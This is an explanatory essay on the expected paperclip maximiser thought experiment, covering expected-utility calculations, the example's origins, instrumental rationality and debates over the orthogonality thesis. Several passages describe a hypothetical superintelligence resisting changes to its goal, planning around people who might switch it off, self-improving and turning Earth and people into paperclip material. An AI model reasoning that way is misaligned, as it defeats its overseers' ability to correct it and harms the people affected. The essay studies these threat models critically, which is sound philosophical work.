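# The expected paperclip maximiser: instrumental rationality and expected-utility maximisation with an arbitrary goal

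## The expected paperclip maximiser defined

An expected paperclip maximiser is an imagined agent that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. "Agent" here means anything that takes in information and acts on it. Philosophers and AI researchers use the maximiser as the standard example of an agent that reasons very well in pursuit of an arbitrary goal. In most tellings it is a very capable AI, but a person who chose actions this way would also fit the definition.

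The usual wording comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI. He drafted it in July 2015, according to the revision history on the AI Alignment Forum (2015), a site for research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. It now appears in *Paperclip maximizer*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI. In the short version, the agent outputs the action it believes will bring the most paperclips into existence. The longer version defines "most" by making the agent's utility linear in the total number of seconds that all paperclips exist, summed over the life of the universe.

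So one clip that lasts a hundred years counts for as much as a hundred clips that last a year each. "Linear" also means that the billionth clip adds as much as the first, so the agent never has enough. The agent doesn't discount the future either, so a clip made in a million years is worth as much as one made today, provided it lasts as long. It might well spend centuries building factories before making any clips.

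### The vocabulary

An *outcome* is a way things could turn out, specified in every respect that matters to the agent's goal. For the paperclip maximiser, two futures with the same total of clip-seconds are equally good, however else they differ. A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because it helps to achieve a final goal. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates the difference with a trip to buy chocolate. You pocket your car keys because you want to drive, and you want to drive because the supermarket has chocolate. If you then hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the chocolate, you take the keys out again, because you wanted them only as a means of getting it.

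A *utility function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. *Probability* here means degree of belief: an agent that gives an outcome a probability of 0.6 is 60 per cent confident of it, whether or not anything in the world happens six times in ten. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability given that action. In symbols, for an action *a*:

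EU(*a*) = sum over all outcomes *o* of P(*o* given *a*) × U(*o*)

The agent calculates this figure for every available action and takes the action with the highest one. When it must act many times and learns along the way, it instead chooses a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to every possible history of actions and observations. The formula stays the same, with the policy in place of the single action.

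In Yudkowsky's worked example, the decision-maker's sister has pneumonia, and the decision-maker assigns utility 1 to her living and 0 to her dying. Her probability of living is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it. These probabilities are also the expected utilities of the two options, so the decision-maker gives her the penicillin. A paperclip maximiser would use the same decision rule with a different utility function.

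Yudkowsky distinguishes utility, which belongs to outcomes, from expected utility, which belongs to actions. Ordinary English blurs the two, but they are as different as wind speed and temperature, even though both are numbers. He imagines a philosopher who holds that a mother cares only about her own states of mind. When the mother dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, the philosopher replies that she must have valued the feeling of importance she attached to her decision. Yudkowsky thinks the philosopher has moved from a claim about which outcomes she valued to a claim about how she rated her actions. The same mistake is easy to make with the paperclip maximiser. It values paperclips and calculates expected utility in order to get them, but it does not value making choices with high expected utility.

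The formula relates actions directly to outcomes and includes no instrumental goals. These come in when the agent works out the probabilities, which requires a model of how one event leads to another. If getting steel almost always leads to more paperclips, the agent can save effort by first planning how to get steel. Steel then has instrumental value, but loses it as soon as the agent believes that steel no longer helps. Yudkowsky treats instrumental value as a computational shortcut, to be dropped wherever the regularity behind it fails. For example, someone who needs to get into a car to drive to the shop will not rip the door off with a steam shovel, because that could stop them driving it.

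### Two machines

Suppose the agent has time either to run an old machine or to build a new one from parts it already has. Running the old machine yields 1,000 clips for certain. Building the new one yields 3,000 clips with probability 0.6, and otherwise none. Every clip lasts equally long, so the agent can count clips and ignore how many seconds each one lasts.

EU(old) = 1 × 1,000 = 1,000

EU(new) = 0.6 × 3,000 + 0.4 × 0 = 1,800

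The agent builds the new machine. It would do so at any probability above one third, because 3,000 times the probability would then exceed 1,000. The paperclips that already exist elsewhere don't affect the choice, since they add the same amount to both options. A difference in durability would matter. If the new machine's clips rusted away in half the time, its expected 1,800 would be worth only 900 of the old kind, and the agent would keep the old machine.

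The figure of 1,800 is an average of two possible outcomes, since the new machine will make either 3,000 clips or none. If it makes none, which the agent gave a probability of 0.4, the agent ends up with nothing when it could have had 1,000. It has still done what the definition requires, because it chose the option with the most expected clips given its beliefs. To maximise the number of clips *actually* made, an agent would have to build the new machine when it was going to work and run the old one when it was not, so it would need to know in advance whether the new machine would work.

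The agent can also fall short because those beliefs are wrong. Suppose machines of the new type work only one time in five. An agent that is 60 per cent confident in them will build them anyway and average 600 clips a try, well below the 1,000 it passes up each time. It is still an expected paperclip maximiser, though a badly informed one, because the definition covers only how an agent acts on its beliefs, not how accurate they are. People who picture a dangerous or impressive paperclip maximiser are also assuming that it predicts well.

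The maximiser compares actions by their expected number of paperclips, which is an average weighted by probability. The short definition, "the action it believes will lead to the greatest number of paperclips", can mislead because it sounds as if the agent compares the most likely result of each action. The two readings lead to different choices if the new machine's chance of working is lowered to 0.4. The most likely result of building it is then no paperclips, but its expected yield is 1,200, and the maximiser builds it even though it believes the machine will probably fail. Why an agent should care about this average, rather than the most likely result or the worst one, needs a separate argument.

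Real agents do not examine every option. The agent might have overlooked a third one, a small repair to the old machine that would have yielded 5,000 clips for certain. It could still fit the LessWrong entry's definition, which allows for a *bounded* maximiser with limited time, memory and data, as long as it prefers the action with more expected paperclips whenever it has evaluated the consequences of two actions. It would violate that condition if it evaluated the repair, found it better and built the new machine anyway.

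This makes the definition easy to satisfy, perhaps too easy. An agent that only ever evaluates one option trivially prefers the best of those it has evaluated, but it could be very bad at making paperclips. The condition determines what the agent's choices aim for, while how much it achieves depends on how many options it finds and how well it judges them.

### Where the example comes from

The thought experiment dates from 2003, and two people have a claim to it. On 11 March, Yudkowsky posted a message to the Extropians mailing list, a discussion group about future technology. Writing about hostile AIs, he mentioned "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips", and remarked that this seems stupid to us only because of our own moral make-up. He did not introduce or explain the idea.

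The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, gave the example its better-known form at a conference in Baden-Baden that summer. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) defined superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and argued that it need not share human motives. Its sole goal could be "something completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, he suggested that this might happen if a well-meaning team of programmers made a big mistake in designing the goal system. The machine would start turning first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

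Yudkowsky's message is the earliest confirmed public mention of the paperclip maximiser, by four to five months, although popular accounts often credit Bostrom alone. The earlier date does not settle who thought of it first, because Bostrom must have written his paper some time before the conference, and he knew Yudkowsky's work, which he cites on other points. Yudkowsky remembers writing an earlier, fuller message, and in February 2023 he offered $200 to whoever could find it, but nobody appears to have done so. Successive revisions of the AI Alignment Forum's *paperclip maximizer* wiki entry credit first Bostrom, then conversations between the two men, and finally Yudkowsky's mailing-list post. It seems fair to credit Yudkowsky with the first known mention and Bostrom with the first developed version.

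That entry on the AI Alignment Forum is now titled *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, which reflects a disagreement about what the example shows. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant an inner alignment failure, in which people aim at some other goal and the system's internal processes settle on one that looks random to humans. Such a system might value tiny molecular shapes that happen to resemble paperclips, hence "squiggles". Many readers instead took the example to describe an outer alignment failure, in which people give the system the wrong goal by telling it to make paperclips, and it obeys too well. Yudkowsky's sentence of March 2003 only weakly supports his account, since it leaves open how the AI came by its goal. Bostrom's version, in which programmers make a mistake in designing the goal system, is closer to the popular reading.

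The dispute hardly matters for the definition. An agent can maximise expected paperclips whether its makers asked for paperclips, made a mistake in requesting something else, or never knew what they had built. Neither 2003 text mentions expected values; the rule of maximising an average over possible outcomes came with the 2015 wording.

### Any goal, and no need for desire

Paperclips stand in for any arbitrary goal. According to the AI Alignment Forum, they suit the purpose because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because they carry little emotional charge, unlike curing cancer or winning a war. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) lists them alongside counting the grains of sand on Boracay and calculating the decimal places of pi for ever. Any of these goals can be the utility function U in the formula, and the rule for choosing actions stays the same. However, being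 able to write down a utility function does not show that a very intelligent agent could have it, so the formula does not settle whether great intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, a claim Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis.

Words like "wants", "prefers" and "believes" suggest that such an agent has an inner life, but the definition requires only that something in the agent functions as probabilities and utilities and that its actions follow from them. Bostrom even allows that a highly intelligent system could be so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to human beliefs and desires. He is also wary of calling instrumental goals "drives", because the word suggests a felt urge that willpower might resist. He points out that people file their tax returns for good instrumental reasons, yet we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

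Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the chess program Stockfish in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). It is hard to win even a pawn from Stockfish because the program is very good at steering games towards positions in which its own side wins, not because it has a passion for pawns or anything else. Saying that Stockfish "wants" to win is a short way of describing how it selects moves, and the paperclip maximiser "wants" paperclips in the same sense.

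The example makes four assumptions. First, the agent's goal is fixed, so it must value the same thing when it switches on the new machine as when it decided to build it. Second, the agent is consequentialist, meaning that it chooses actions for their predicted results and has no rule or habit that could override the comparison. (This is distinct from the ethical theory called consequentialism.) Third, the agent has an expectation to maximise, which requires a probability for every outcome, a utility on a scale that makes averages meaningful, and a sum that comes to a definite number. Fourth, the agent has enough computing power. Two machines are easy to compare, but an agent with ten possible acts at each of twenty steps already faces 10^20 different sequences, and Yudkowsky concedes that his simple decision system is not an efficient way to compute decisions in the real world.

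## Instrumental rationality and the choice of goals

An agent can maximise expected utility with any goal, but people often call goals themselves irrational, and most would say that a life spent making paperclips is irrational. If they are right, a sufficiently intelligent agent might notice that its goal is a mistake and start wanting something else. Whether that follows depends on what "rational" and "intelligent" mean.

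*Instrumental rationality* means taking suitable means to one's goals, whatever those goals are. In *Instrumental Rationality*, the philosopher Jonathan Way gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for them to stop buying cigarettes and spend less time around smokers, and irrational to do nothing. This would be true even if giving up were a bad idea.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) distinguishes two questions about whether a person is "rational": whether her intentions fit together with her beliefs, and whether she has good reason to do what she does. A woman who wants a gin and tonic and pours it from a bottle of petrol that she believes is gin acts coherently, but she has no good reason to drink petrol. A madman who wants a nuclear war also acts coherently when he presses the button that he knows will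 start one. Philosophers who think all reasons come from desires have to say that he ought to press it, while those who think reasons depend on what is valuable can deny this.

Like the madman, the paperclip maximiser makes choices that fit its goal and its beliefs, and its definition requires no other kind of rationality. Someone can accept this and still hold that the goal is unreasonable and the conduct monstrous.

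Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He treats this as roughly the same thing as instrumental rationality, but an agent can be instrumentally rational without being very intelligent in this sense. For example, an agent that keeps building unreliable machines because it overrates them acts sensibly given its beliefs, but it predicts badly.

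Bostrom tests his definition on a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares equally about the quality of all his future experiences, except that he never minds the prospect of pain on a Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he hates the pain as much as anyone would, but on Monday he would choose agony the next day over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be superb at means-ends reasoning. He could find a surgeon who operates on Tuesdays, predict that he will want to cancel on the day, and pay a nonrefundable deposit. The case shows that an odd preference need not come from poor planning, though the man's other concerns are human ones, whereas the maximiser cares only about paperclips.

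### The means-end requirement

Philosophers have found it hard to say what an instrumentally irrational person does wrong. John Broome, whose example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, imagines being in a burning hotel, intending to live, and knowing that the only escape is through the open window. He sits on the windowsill singing happily until the flames consume him. His mistake is a combination of attitudes, not a false belief. He intends an end (the philosophers' word for a goal), believes he will achieve it only if he intends a certain means, and does not intend that means. The *means-end requirement* forbids this combination.

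Instrumental rationality does not require people to take the means to something they merely want, so a person who would love a BMW but refuses to take the kind of job that would pay for one is not irrational. It also does not require a particular means when others would do. Someone who intends to go to Alaska can refuse to fly if she could also go by sea.

An agent could therefore meet the requirement and still fall well short of maximising expected utility. For example, the agent can either run its old machine for 1,000 paperclips or build a new one with an expected yield of 1,800. Both are ways of making paperclips and neither is necessary, so the means-end requirement allows either. A rule that selects the new machine must also weigh amounts against probabilities.

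There are two readings of the requirement, and they differ in what exactly it requires:

- Narrow scope: if you intend the end and believe the means is necessary, then you are required to intend the means.
- Wide scope: you are required to make it the case that, if you intend the end and believe the means is necessary, you intend the means.

The difference between the narrow and wide readings matters when the means is terrible. Stephen Finlay, in *Against All Reason?*, first published in 2009, supposes that his goal is to give his wife a sapphire ring for their anniversary and that the only way to get one is to steal it. On the narrow reading, he is rationally required to steal. Finlay thinks this can't be right, because the reasonable thing to do is to give up on the ring. The wide reading permits this, since he can comply by intending to steal, dropping the goal, or ceasing to believe that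 theft is the only way.

However, the wide reading helps only if the person can drop the goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* considers a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. If he can change neither the intention nor the belief, the only way to comply is to intend the killing. Given the plausible principle that one ought to take any necessary means to what one ought to do, it follows that he ought to intend the killing. Michael Bratman replies that our reason to be coherent comes from our reason to govern ourselves, and that someone who cannot revise a goal is not governing himself in that respect, so the reason lapses. But the ruler might still seem to govern himself if he does not know that he is stuck and deliberates carefully before choosing murder.

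A paperclip maximiser that cannot change its goal is in the ruler's position, and the two readings leave it with the same options. If it could change its goal, giving up the goal of making paperclips would satisfy the wide reading just as well as making them. So the means-end requirement does not explain why an agent would keep its goal. Any explanation has to come from what the agent expects to happen if the goal changes.

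### Can the requirement stand alone?

Christine Korsgaard (2008) argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, that it is incoherent to think, as many people do, that reason can determine how we should pursue our goals but not which goals we should have. She concludes that nobody can be required to take the means to their ends unless there are also some ends they are required to have.

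Korsgaard's argument relies on the idea that a rule can guide people only if they can break it. *The Myth of Egoism* (Korsgaard 1999) describes someone who adds dry vermouth and olives to a glass of white vinegar, thinking it is vodka. She has made a factual mistake, but nothing is wrong with her will. To be truly irrational, she would have to fail by her own standards. Suppose that a person's end is whatever she wants most at the moment. If she loses her nerve and avoids the necessary means, what she now wants most is to avoid trouble, so her end has changed and she has broken no rule. To say that she failed, we have to treat the original end as a commitment that still bound her after she lost her nerve. Korsgaard thinks such a commitment involves seeing the end as good in some way and as something there is reason to pursue. If so, the rule about means depends on reasons for ends.

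The Stanford Encyclopedia entry raises the objection that people sometimes pursue things in which they see nothing good, and can do so well or badly. This seems a good objection, because if someone can be instrumentally irrational in pursuing an end she does not endorse, then endorsement can't be what makes the rule apply.

The Humean reply goes further and gives up the rule. David Hume held that reason discovers what is true and false. Passions, intentions and actions cannot conflict with reason because, unlike beliefs, they do not represent the world as being any particular way. So he denied that a man goes against reason if he would rather see the world destroyed than have his finger scratched. By the same argument, someone who fails to take the means to his ends does not go against reason either. Many scholars now read Hume as a sceptic about practical reason altogether, though he is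 often credited with the view that means-end rationality is the only kind of practical rationality.

Finlay defends this more radical Hume. He accepts Korsgaard's claim that a rule about means would need further rules of reason to support it, but he thinks there are none, and concludes that there is no rule about means either. He sets two tests for a genuine command of reason: people must be able to disobey it, and it must be evidently reasonable to expect them to obey. *Against All Reason?* argues that no version of the means-end rule passes both tests. If the rule applies to everything a person desires, it asks too much. Someone who values world peace, but believes that the only way to get it is to slaughter half the world's population, need not either start killing or stop valuing peace. A stricter notion of having an end makes the demand more reasonable, but then it is hard to see how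 anyone could disobey it, because a person who refuses every necessary means no longer seems to have the end. The case of the man on the windowsill is awkward for Finlay, who would have to say that the man does not really intend to live.

The disagreement between Korsgaard and Finlay matters little for the maximiser, because it is about what agents are *obliged* to do. A machine could act on the expected-utility formula without any obligation to, much as a calculator adds without a duty to add. Korsgaard herself says that a principle nobody could violate by their own lights would merely describe how certain judgements affect the will. That seems a fair account of the formula's role in a perfect maximiser. Kantians might refuse to call such a machine a rational agent, but this would not change how it behaves.

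### The orthogonality thesis

The example does need a claim about which agents are possible, such as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent it is. He allows for some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal. An agent may also need some intelligence to have a goal at all, since the goal has to be connected to how it makes decisions. A mind that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom adds that the thesis concerns logical possibility, so it does not imply that giving a superintelligence a goal of one's choosing would be easy.

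Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, says that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. Maximising paperclips is not a goal of either kind.

Armstrong also points out that anyone who rejects even this restricted thesis must believe that there is some goal, G, that no efficient agent in the real world could have. A human society that badly wanted to build such an agent would then fail, even with a million years and huge resources. He thinks it also follows that a society highly motivated to achieve G could not do so by its own efforts, which runs against everything we know about people. That last step is less secure than he suggests. People who made paperclips because someone had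 threatened or bribed them would want them only as a means, and his opponent could say that this is very different from wanting them for their own sake.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI, tries to close this gap. It separates a weak form of the thesis, that some possible agent pursues paperclips effectively, from a strong form, that such an agent need not be any more complicated or less efficient than other agents. Whether a strange goal costs efficiency is partly a question about limited computing power. The weak form rests on an argument that one can set out in steps:

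1. How many paperclips would result from a given policy is a question of fact.
2. Which policy would result in the most paperclips is also a question of fact, since answering it only means comparing those numbers.
3. An agent can answer questions of fact without deciding what is good or what anyone ought to do.
4. So an agent could be excellent at finding the policy that yields the most paperclips without ever judging that paperclips are worth having.
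5. Some possible agent carries out whichever policy it finds in this way.
6. So some possible agent is excellent at getting paperclips, and acts to get them without any further reason.

The first two steps look safe. A real agent would have to work with expected numbers of paperclips, which depend on its beliefs as well as on the facts, but this requires no value judgement. People could answer such questions too. If aliens credibly offered us a million dollars for every paperclip, to use Arbital's example, we would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make lots of them.

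The third step comes from Hume, who noticed that writers on morality slide from statements about what *is* to statements about what *ought* to be. He thought nobody could derive an ought from an is alone. The argument requires only the weaker claim that we can settle many factual questions without settling any moral ones. For example, we can find out whether it is sunny without deciding whether we ought to go outside.

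No agent can investigate everything, so it has to choose which experiments to run and which questions to think about. Those choices seem to require some view of what is important. Arbital answers that the agent can rank questions by how much the answers would help it make paperclips. It would study electromagnetism for that reason and wouldn't need to be curious. This works as long as the agent can estimate which research will be useful, though no agent can do that perfectly, whatever its goal.

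An opponent should attack the fifth step, which is that some agent could be moved by the answer to a factual question in the way that people are moved by thinking that something is good. If so, a maximiser that dismantles a person for her atoms need not think that her life has no value. It has worked out that doing so leads to more paperclips, without considering the value of her life at all. Since the maximiser acts without considering value, we could learn a lot from watching it about how to make paperclips without learning whether they matter, so the thesis doesn't imply moral relativism.

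### Minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5

Critics can reply that arguments like this prove too much, since they might equally show that some highly intelligent minds believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Arbital concedes that this objection works against some popular arguments for orthogonality. One is based on the number of possible minds. If it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, so surely some of them want paperclips. But then surely some also believe that 2 + 2 = 5, and we would expect those minds to be handicapped in other ways. Another is that some process in the brain makes us rank curing cancer above making paperclips, and a different process could produce the opposite ranking. But a different process could also produce different beliefs about arithmetic.

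The argument from factual questions holds up better. An agent that thought 2 + 2 = 5 would order the wrong amount of wire, miscount its paperclips and build machines that didn't fit together, because the error would spread into its predictions. Preferring paperclips to cures for cancer does not lead to any false prediction about wire or cancer, so changing that preference seems to leave the agent's picture of the world intact.

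Someone who believes in objective moral truths could answer that the maximiser does have a false belief, or at least a gap in its knowledge, because it has missed the fact that paperclips aren't worth having. If so, we still need to ask whether learning this fact would change what the maximiser does.

### Would moral facts change its goal?

Hume thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, and that some desire is always necessary. On this theory, a paperclip maximiser could learn every moral truth and carry on as before, because it would have no desire to act on those truths.

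Many philosophers reject this theory, and Bostrom gives three ways in which the orthogonality thesis could be true even if they are right. An agent might have a standing desire for paperclips that is strong enough to override whatever its beliefs motivate it to do. A highly intelligent agent might lack any of the beliefs that motivate people without a desire. Or the agent might be so alien that talk of beliefs and desires hardly applies to it. The first suggestion is not very persuasive by itself, because an opponent will say that moral insight would weaken the desire. The second is more promising, since it is hard to see why being good at engineering and strategy would require the motivating beliefs.

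The most direct challenge to the orthogonality thesis is the view that moral facts would motivate anyone who fully grasped them. Bostrom replies that an agent could have impeccable instrumental rationality and still lack whatever faculty full moral understanding requires. Arbital gives the example of a maximiser that predicts with extreme accuracy everything humans will say and think about right and wrong. If defenders of the view insist that this maximiser still does not truly understand morality, they concede that it can predict and plan just as well without that understanding. To refute the thesis, they would have to show that a lack of moral understanding makes an agent worse at predicting or planning.

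In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström lists three claims that would all have to be true for morality to stop a superintelligent maximiser: there is an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and any such agent that knows it will act on it. Philosophers dispute all three. Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and he doubts it but does not rule it out. He also points out that humans might not be safe even if it holds. If the true morality required agents to create as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence might replace human beings with matter arranged to feel more pleasure per kilogram.

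### Instrumental and general intelligence

Häggström was answering a 2021 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who think the usual argument for AI risk relies on two different meanings of "intelligence". As they present it, the argument is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, and that superintelligent AI is therefore an existential risk. They think the claim about losing control concerns *general* intelligence, which covers everything humans can do with their minds, including ethical reflection, while the claim about goals concerns only *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals one has. In their view, an AI with general intelligence could reflect on its goal, see how terrible it is to kill everyone for paperclips, and change its mind.

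Müller and Cannon give the example of a superintelligent AI whose goal is to win at Go. People who worry about AI risk readily suppose that it might think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why it wouldn't also realise that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal.

Häggström accepts that the AI could consider the idea, but he sees no reason to expect it to agree. Intelligence involves rejecting falsehoods as well as discovering truths, and a more intelligent agent is *less* likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the statement about killing humans is false, because by stipulation the number of wins stays the same. If it means more suffering or less pleasure in the world, the AI can accept that the statement is true and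 still not care. Häggström concludes that all of an agent's reflection, including ethical reflection, can serve its existing goal, so the risk argument requires only instrumental intelligence.

This answers the charge of equivocation by showing how an agent could fully understand ethical claims without being moved by them, but it does not show that such an agent is possible. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a supremely intelligent maximiser couldn't rise above its narrow goal, Häggström replied that an agent that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser. That is true by definition, but it leaves open whether any superintelligent agent could fit the definition. Häggström admits that his reasoning is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals of this kind are possible, and the Tall Order would undermine that assumption.

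### Minds in which knowledge and values grew together

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen (2026) argues against orthogonality without relying on moral facts. He argues that knowledge and values evolved together in living things and cannot be separated. Bitterness, for example, is both an unpleasant taste and a prediction that the food may be poisonous. Vision picks out dangers and opportunities and filters out most other things. Values therefore limit what a creature attends to, and Heylighen thinks that any real-world intelligence needs such filters. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces around 4 × 10^88 sequences, more than there are particles in the universe. An agent that first built a neutral model of the world and then evaluated every possible plan would never act.

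Heylighen thinks large language models avoid this problem by absorbing human values along with human knowledge. They learn from human writing to produce plausible continuations of a text. If someone asked such a model to design a system that maximises paperclip production, it would draw on what people have written about factories and materials. Heylighen sees zero probability that it would suggest human flesh as a raw material, except perhaps if it had been trained on discussions of Bostrom's thought experiment.

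Heylighen is right that an intelligent agent needs some way of telling what is relevant, but his argument does not show that the agent's sense of relevance has to resemble ours. A maximiser could learn to notice steel, electricity and people who might switch it off, and to ignore music. The astronomical number of possible plans is just as much of a problem for an agent that wants to cure cancer, so it is an argument against exhaustive calculation, not against the goal of making paperclips. Values and knowledge evolved together in animals, but this does not show that they must go together in every possible mind, as Heylighen would need to show to refute the weak form of the thesis.

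Heylighen's description of language models also fits the orthogonality thesis better than he acknowledges. He says that their goals come from their users, and he wants developers to install guardrails because some users will ask for help with bombs or blackmail. If the same system can help a teacher or a terrorist depending on who is asking, then its abilities are not tied to one set of values. Heylighen may still be right that training on human writing is unlikely to produce a single-minded maximiser, but this would not contradict the thesis, which is not about how likely such an agent is.

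## Choosing actions by their predicted consequences

Knowing that an agent values only paperclips is not enough to predict what it will do. Suppose it has an opportunity to make itself more intelligent. Most people would guess that it takes the opportunity, because a more intelligent agent could make more paperclips. In Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, Yudkowsky points out that this guess relies on four assumptions:

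1. The agent can forecast what will happen if it improves itself and what will happen if it doesn't.
2. It forecasts more paperclips if it does.
3. It ranks outcomes by how many paperclips they contain.
4. It takes the action that it predicts will lead to more paperclips.

An agent that meets all four conditions makes *consequentialist choices*. If any condition fails, we can no longer infer that the agent will improve itself. An agent that has no idea what the upgrade would do cannot favour it for its effect on paperclips. If the agent expects the upgrade to take fifty years and its factory to last only ten, it forecasts fewer paperclips from upgrading and declines, even if the forecast is wrong. An agent that cares only about staying exactly as it is could make the same forecasts as a paperclip maximiser and still refuse the upgrade.

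The fourth condition matters because a system can find a good action and then do something else. Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, combines a neural network that suggests moves with a program that searches ahead. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the network without the search. They identified the move each layer favoured and collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the winning move but the final output was a different one. In 97 per cent of such puzzles, the network's own estimate of its winning chances was higher after the winning move than after the one it chose. Many of the lost solutions involved sacrificing a piece, and the last layers tended to favour safer play. When the researchers steered the network away from this preference, it chose the winning move in 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. Assuming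 that the network plays the best move it finds would have led to the wrong prediction in all 8,648 puzzles.

### Searching forwards and backwards

A forward planner starts from the present state of the world. It lists the actions possible there, works out the state each one would lead to, and repeats this from each new state until it reaches the goal. *Forward Planning*, part of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's online textbook at artint.info, uses the example of a delivery robot that starts in a coffee shop. The robot has three possible actions at first and up to four later, so the number of paths grows quickly.

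Chess programs also search forwards, but they have to allow for an opponent's replies. In the full Leela engine, the network estimates which moves are worth exploring and predicts the result of the game from each position the search reaches. The search spends more time on moves that look promising, and the engine plays the move it has explored most.

The paperclip maximiser has no goal state at which it could stop searching, because more paperclips are always better. It would have to follow each path as far as it could, estimate how many paperclips the path leads to, and compare the estimates.

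A backward planner starts from the goal and works out what the last step could be. In artint.info's *Regression Planning*, a robot's goal is that a man called Sam no longer wants coffee. The only action that achieves this is delivering coffee to him, which requires the robot to be in his office with the coffee. The robot can't have just picked the coffee up, because then it would be in the shop, so the previous step must be carrying the coffee to the office. Before that, it must pick up the coffee in the shop, where it already is. Each requirement the planner finds along the way is an instrumental goal.

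Working backwards saves effort when an agent could do thousands of things now and only a few of them matter to the goal. But this method needs a definite target, and "as many paperclips as possible" isn't one. The maximiser could choose a target such as having a second factory, work out how to get there, and then compare how many paperclips it expects from that target with how many it expects from others.

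A chess program predicts only what will happen on the board. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a person who makes a chess move to win a game, so that they can win a tournament, collect the prize money, rent a car and drive to the supermarket for milk. That person has to know about money and cars as well as chess. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser that could reason only about wire and machines might run a factory well, but it could not plan to patent a better machine and spend the royalties on steel.

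We can sometimes predict where a good planner will end up without predicting how it will get there. Someone who plays chess against a far stronger opponent can be confident of losing without knowing the opponent's next move. Yudkowsky adds that, once a program is much stronger than any human, descriptions such as "it tries to control the centre" add nothing to "it makes the moves that will win". A reader of the entry objects that two superhuman programs might still have recognisable styles, one daring and one cautious. This seems possible if several moves are equally sure to win, since the predicted result is then no reason to choose one over another.

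### Testing the machine first

A planner can also take actions only to learn something. The agent with two machines expected 1,000 paperclips from running the old one and 1,800 from building the new one, which had a 0.6 chance of making 3,000 and would otherwise make none. Suppose it can first run a test that reveals whether the new machine will work. The test would reduce its total by 200 paperclips but leave enough time to use either machine. The agent could then build the new machine if the result is good and run the old one if not.

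EU(test first) = 0.6 × 3,000 + 0.4 × 1,000 − 200 = 2,000

This is better than either of the original options, so the agent runs the test even though its utility function assigns no value to knowledge itself. In the cases where the new machine would have failed, the test lets the agent get 1,000 paperclips instead of none. Those cases have a probability of 0.4, so the test raises the expected number of paperclips by 400, and the agent would give up at most that many to run it.

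The test would be worth nothing if it could not change the agent's decision. For example, if even a faulty new machine made 1,200 paperclips, the agent would build it whatever the result. An unreliable test is worth less than a perfect one. If the test were right only 80 per cent of the time, following it would yield an average of 1,880 paperclips before subtracting those given up to run it. That average is only 80 more than the agent expects without testing, so the agent would not give up 200 for the test.

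artint.info's *The Value of Information and Control* treats looking for information like any other action. In one of its examples, checking for smoke costs 20 units of utility and brings no direct reward, but the best policy still includes checking after a report of a possible fire.

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms discusses a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 and that Frank Ramsey had sketched in the 1920s. Under the theorem, an agent that maximises expected utility never does worse in expectation by deciding after a free test than by deciding straight away. An agent that decides now has to pick one action for all cases, and the best available average is 1,800. An agent that waits can pick the best action for each test result, which averages 0.6 × 3,000 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 2,200. Waiting can't be worse, because the agent could still choose the same action whatever the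 result.

The theorem assumes that the test doesn't spoil the thing it tests. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. The theorem also assumes that the agent expects to draw the right conclusion from the result and to choose well afterwards. If a prisoner expects a worm in his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever the test shows, he has no reason to want the test.

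### Systems that only seem to plan

Some systems behave as if they chose actions for their results, although they make no forecasts. Yudkowsky calls them *pseudoconsequentialist*. Natural selection has no model of flies or webs, but it produced webs that catch prey so well they look planned, because spiders whose genes led them to build better webs left more offspring. Similarly, a program that has learned to play the video game Pong might repeat paddle movements that won in the past without predicting their effects.

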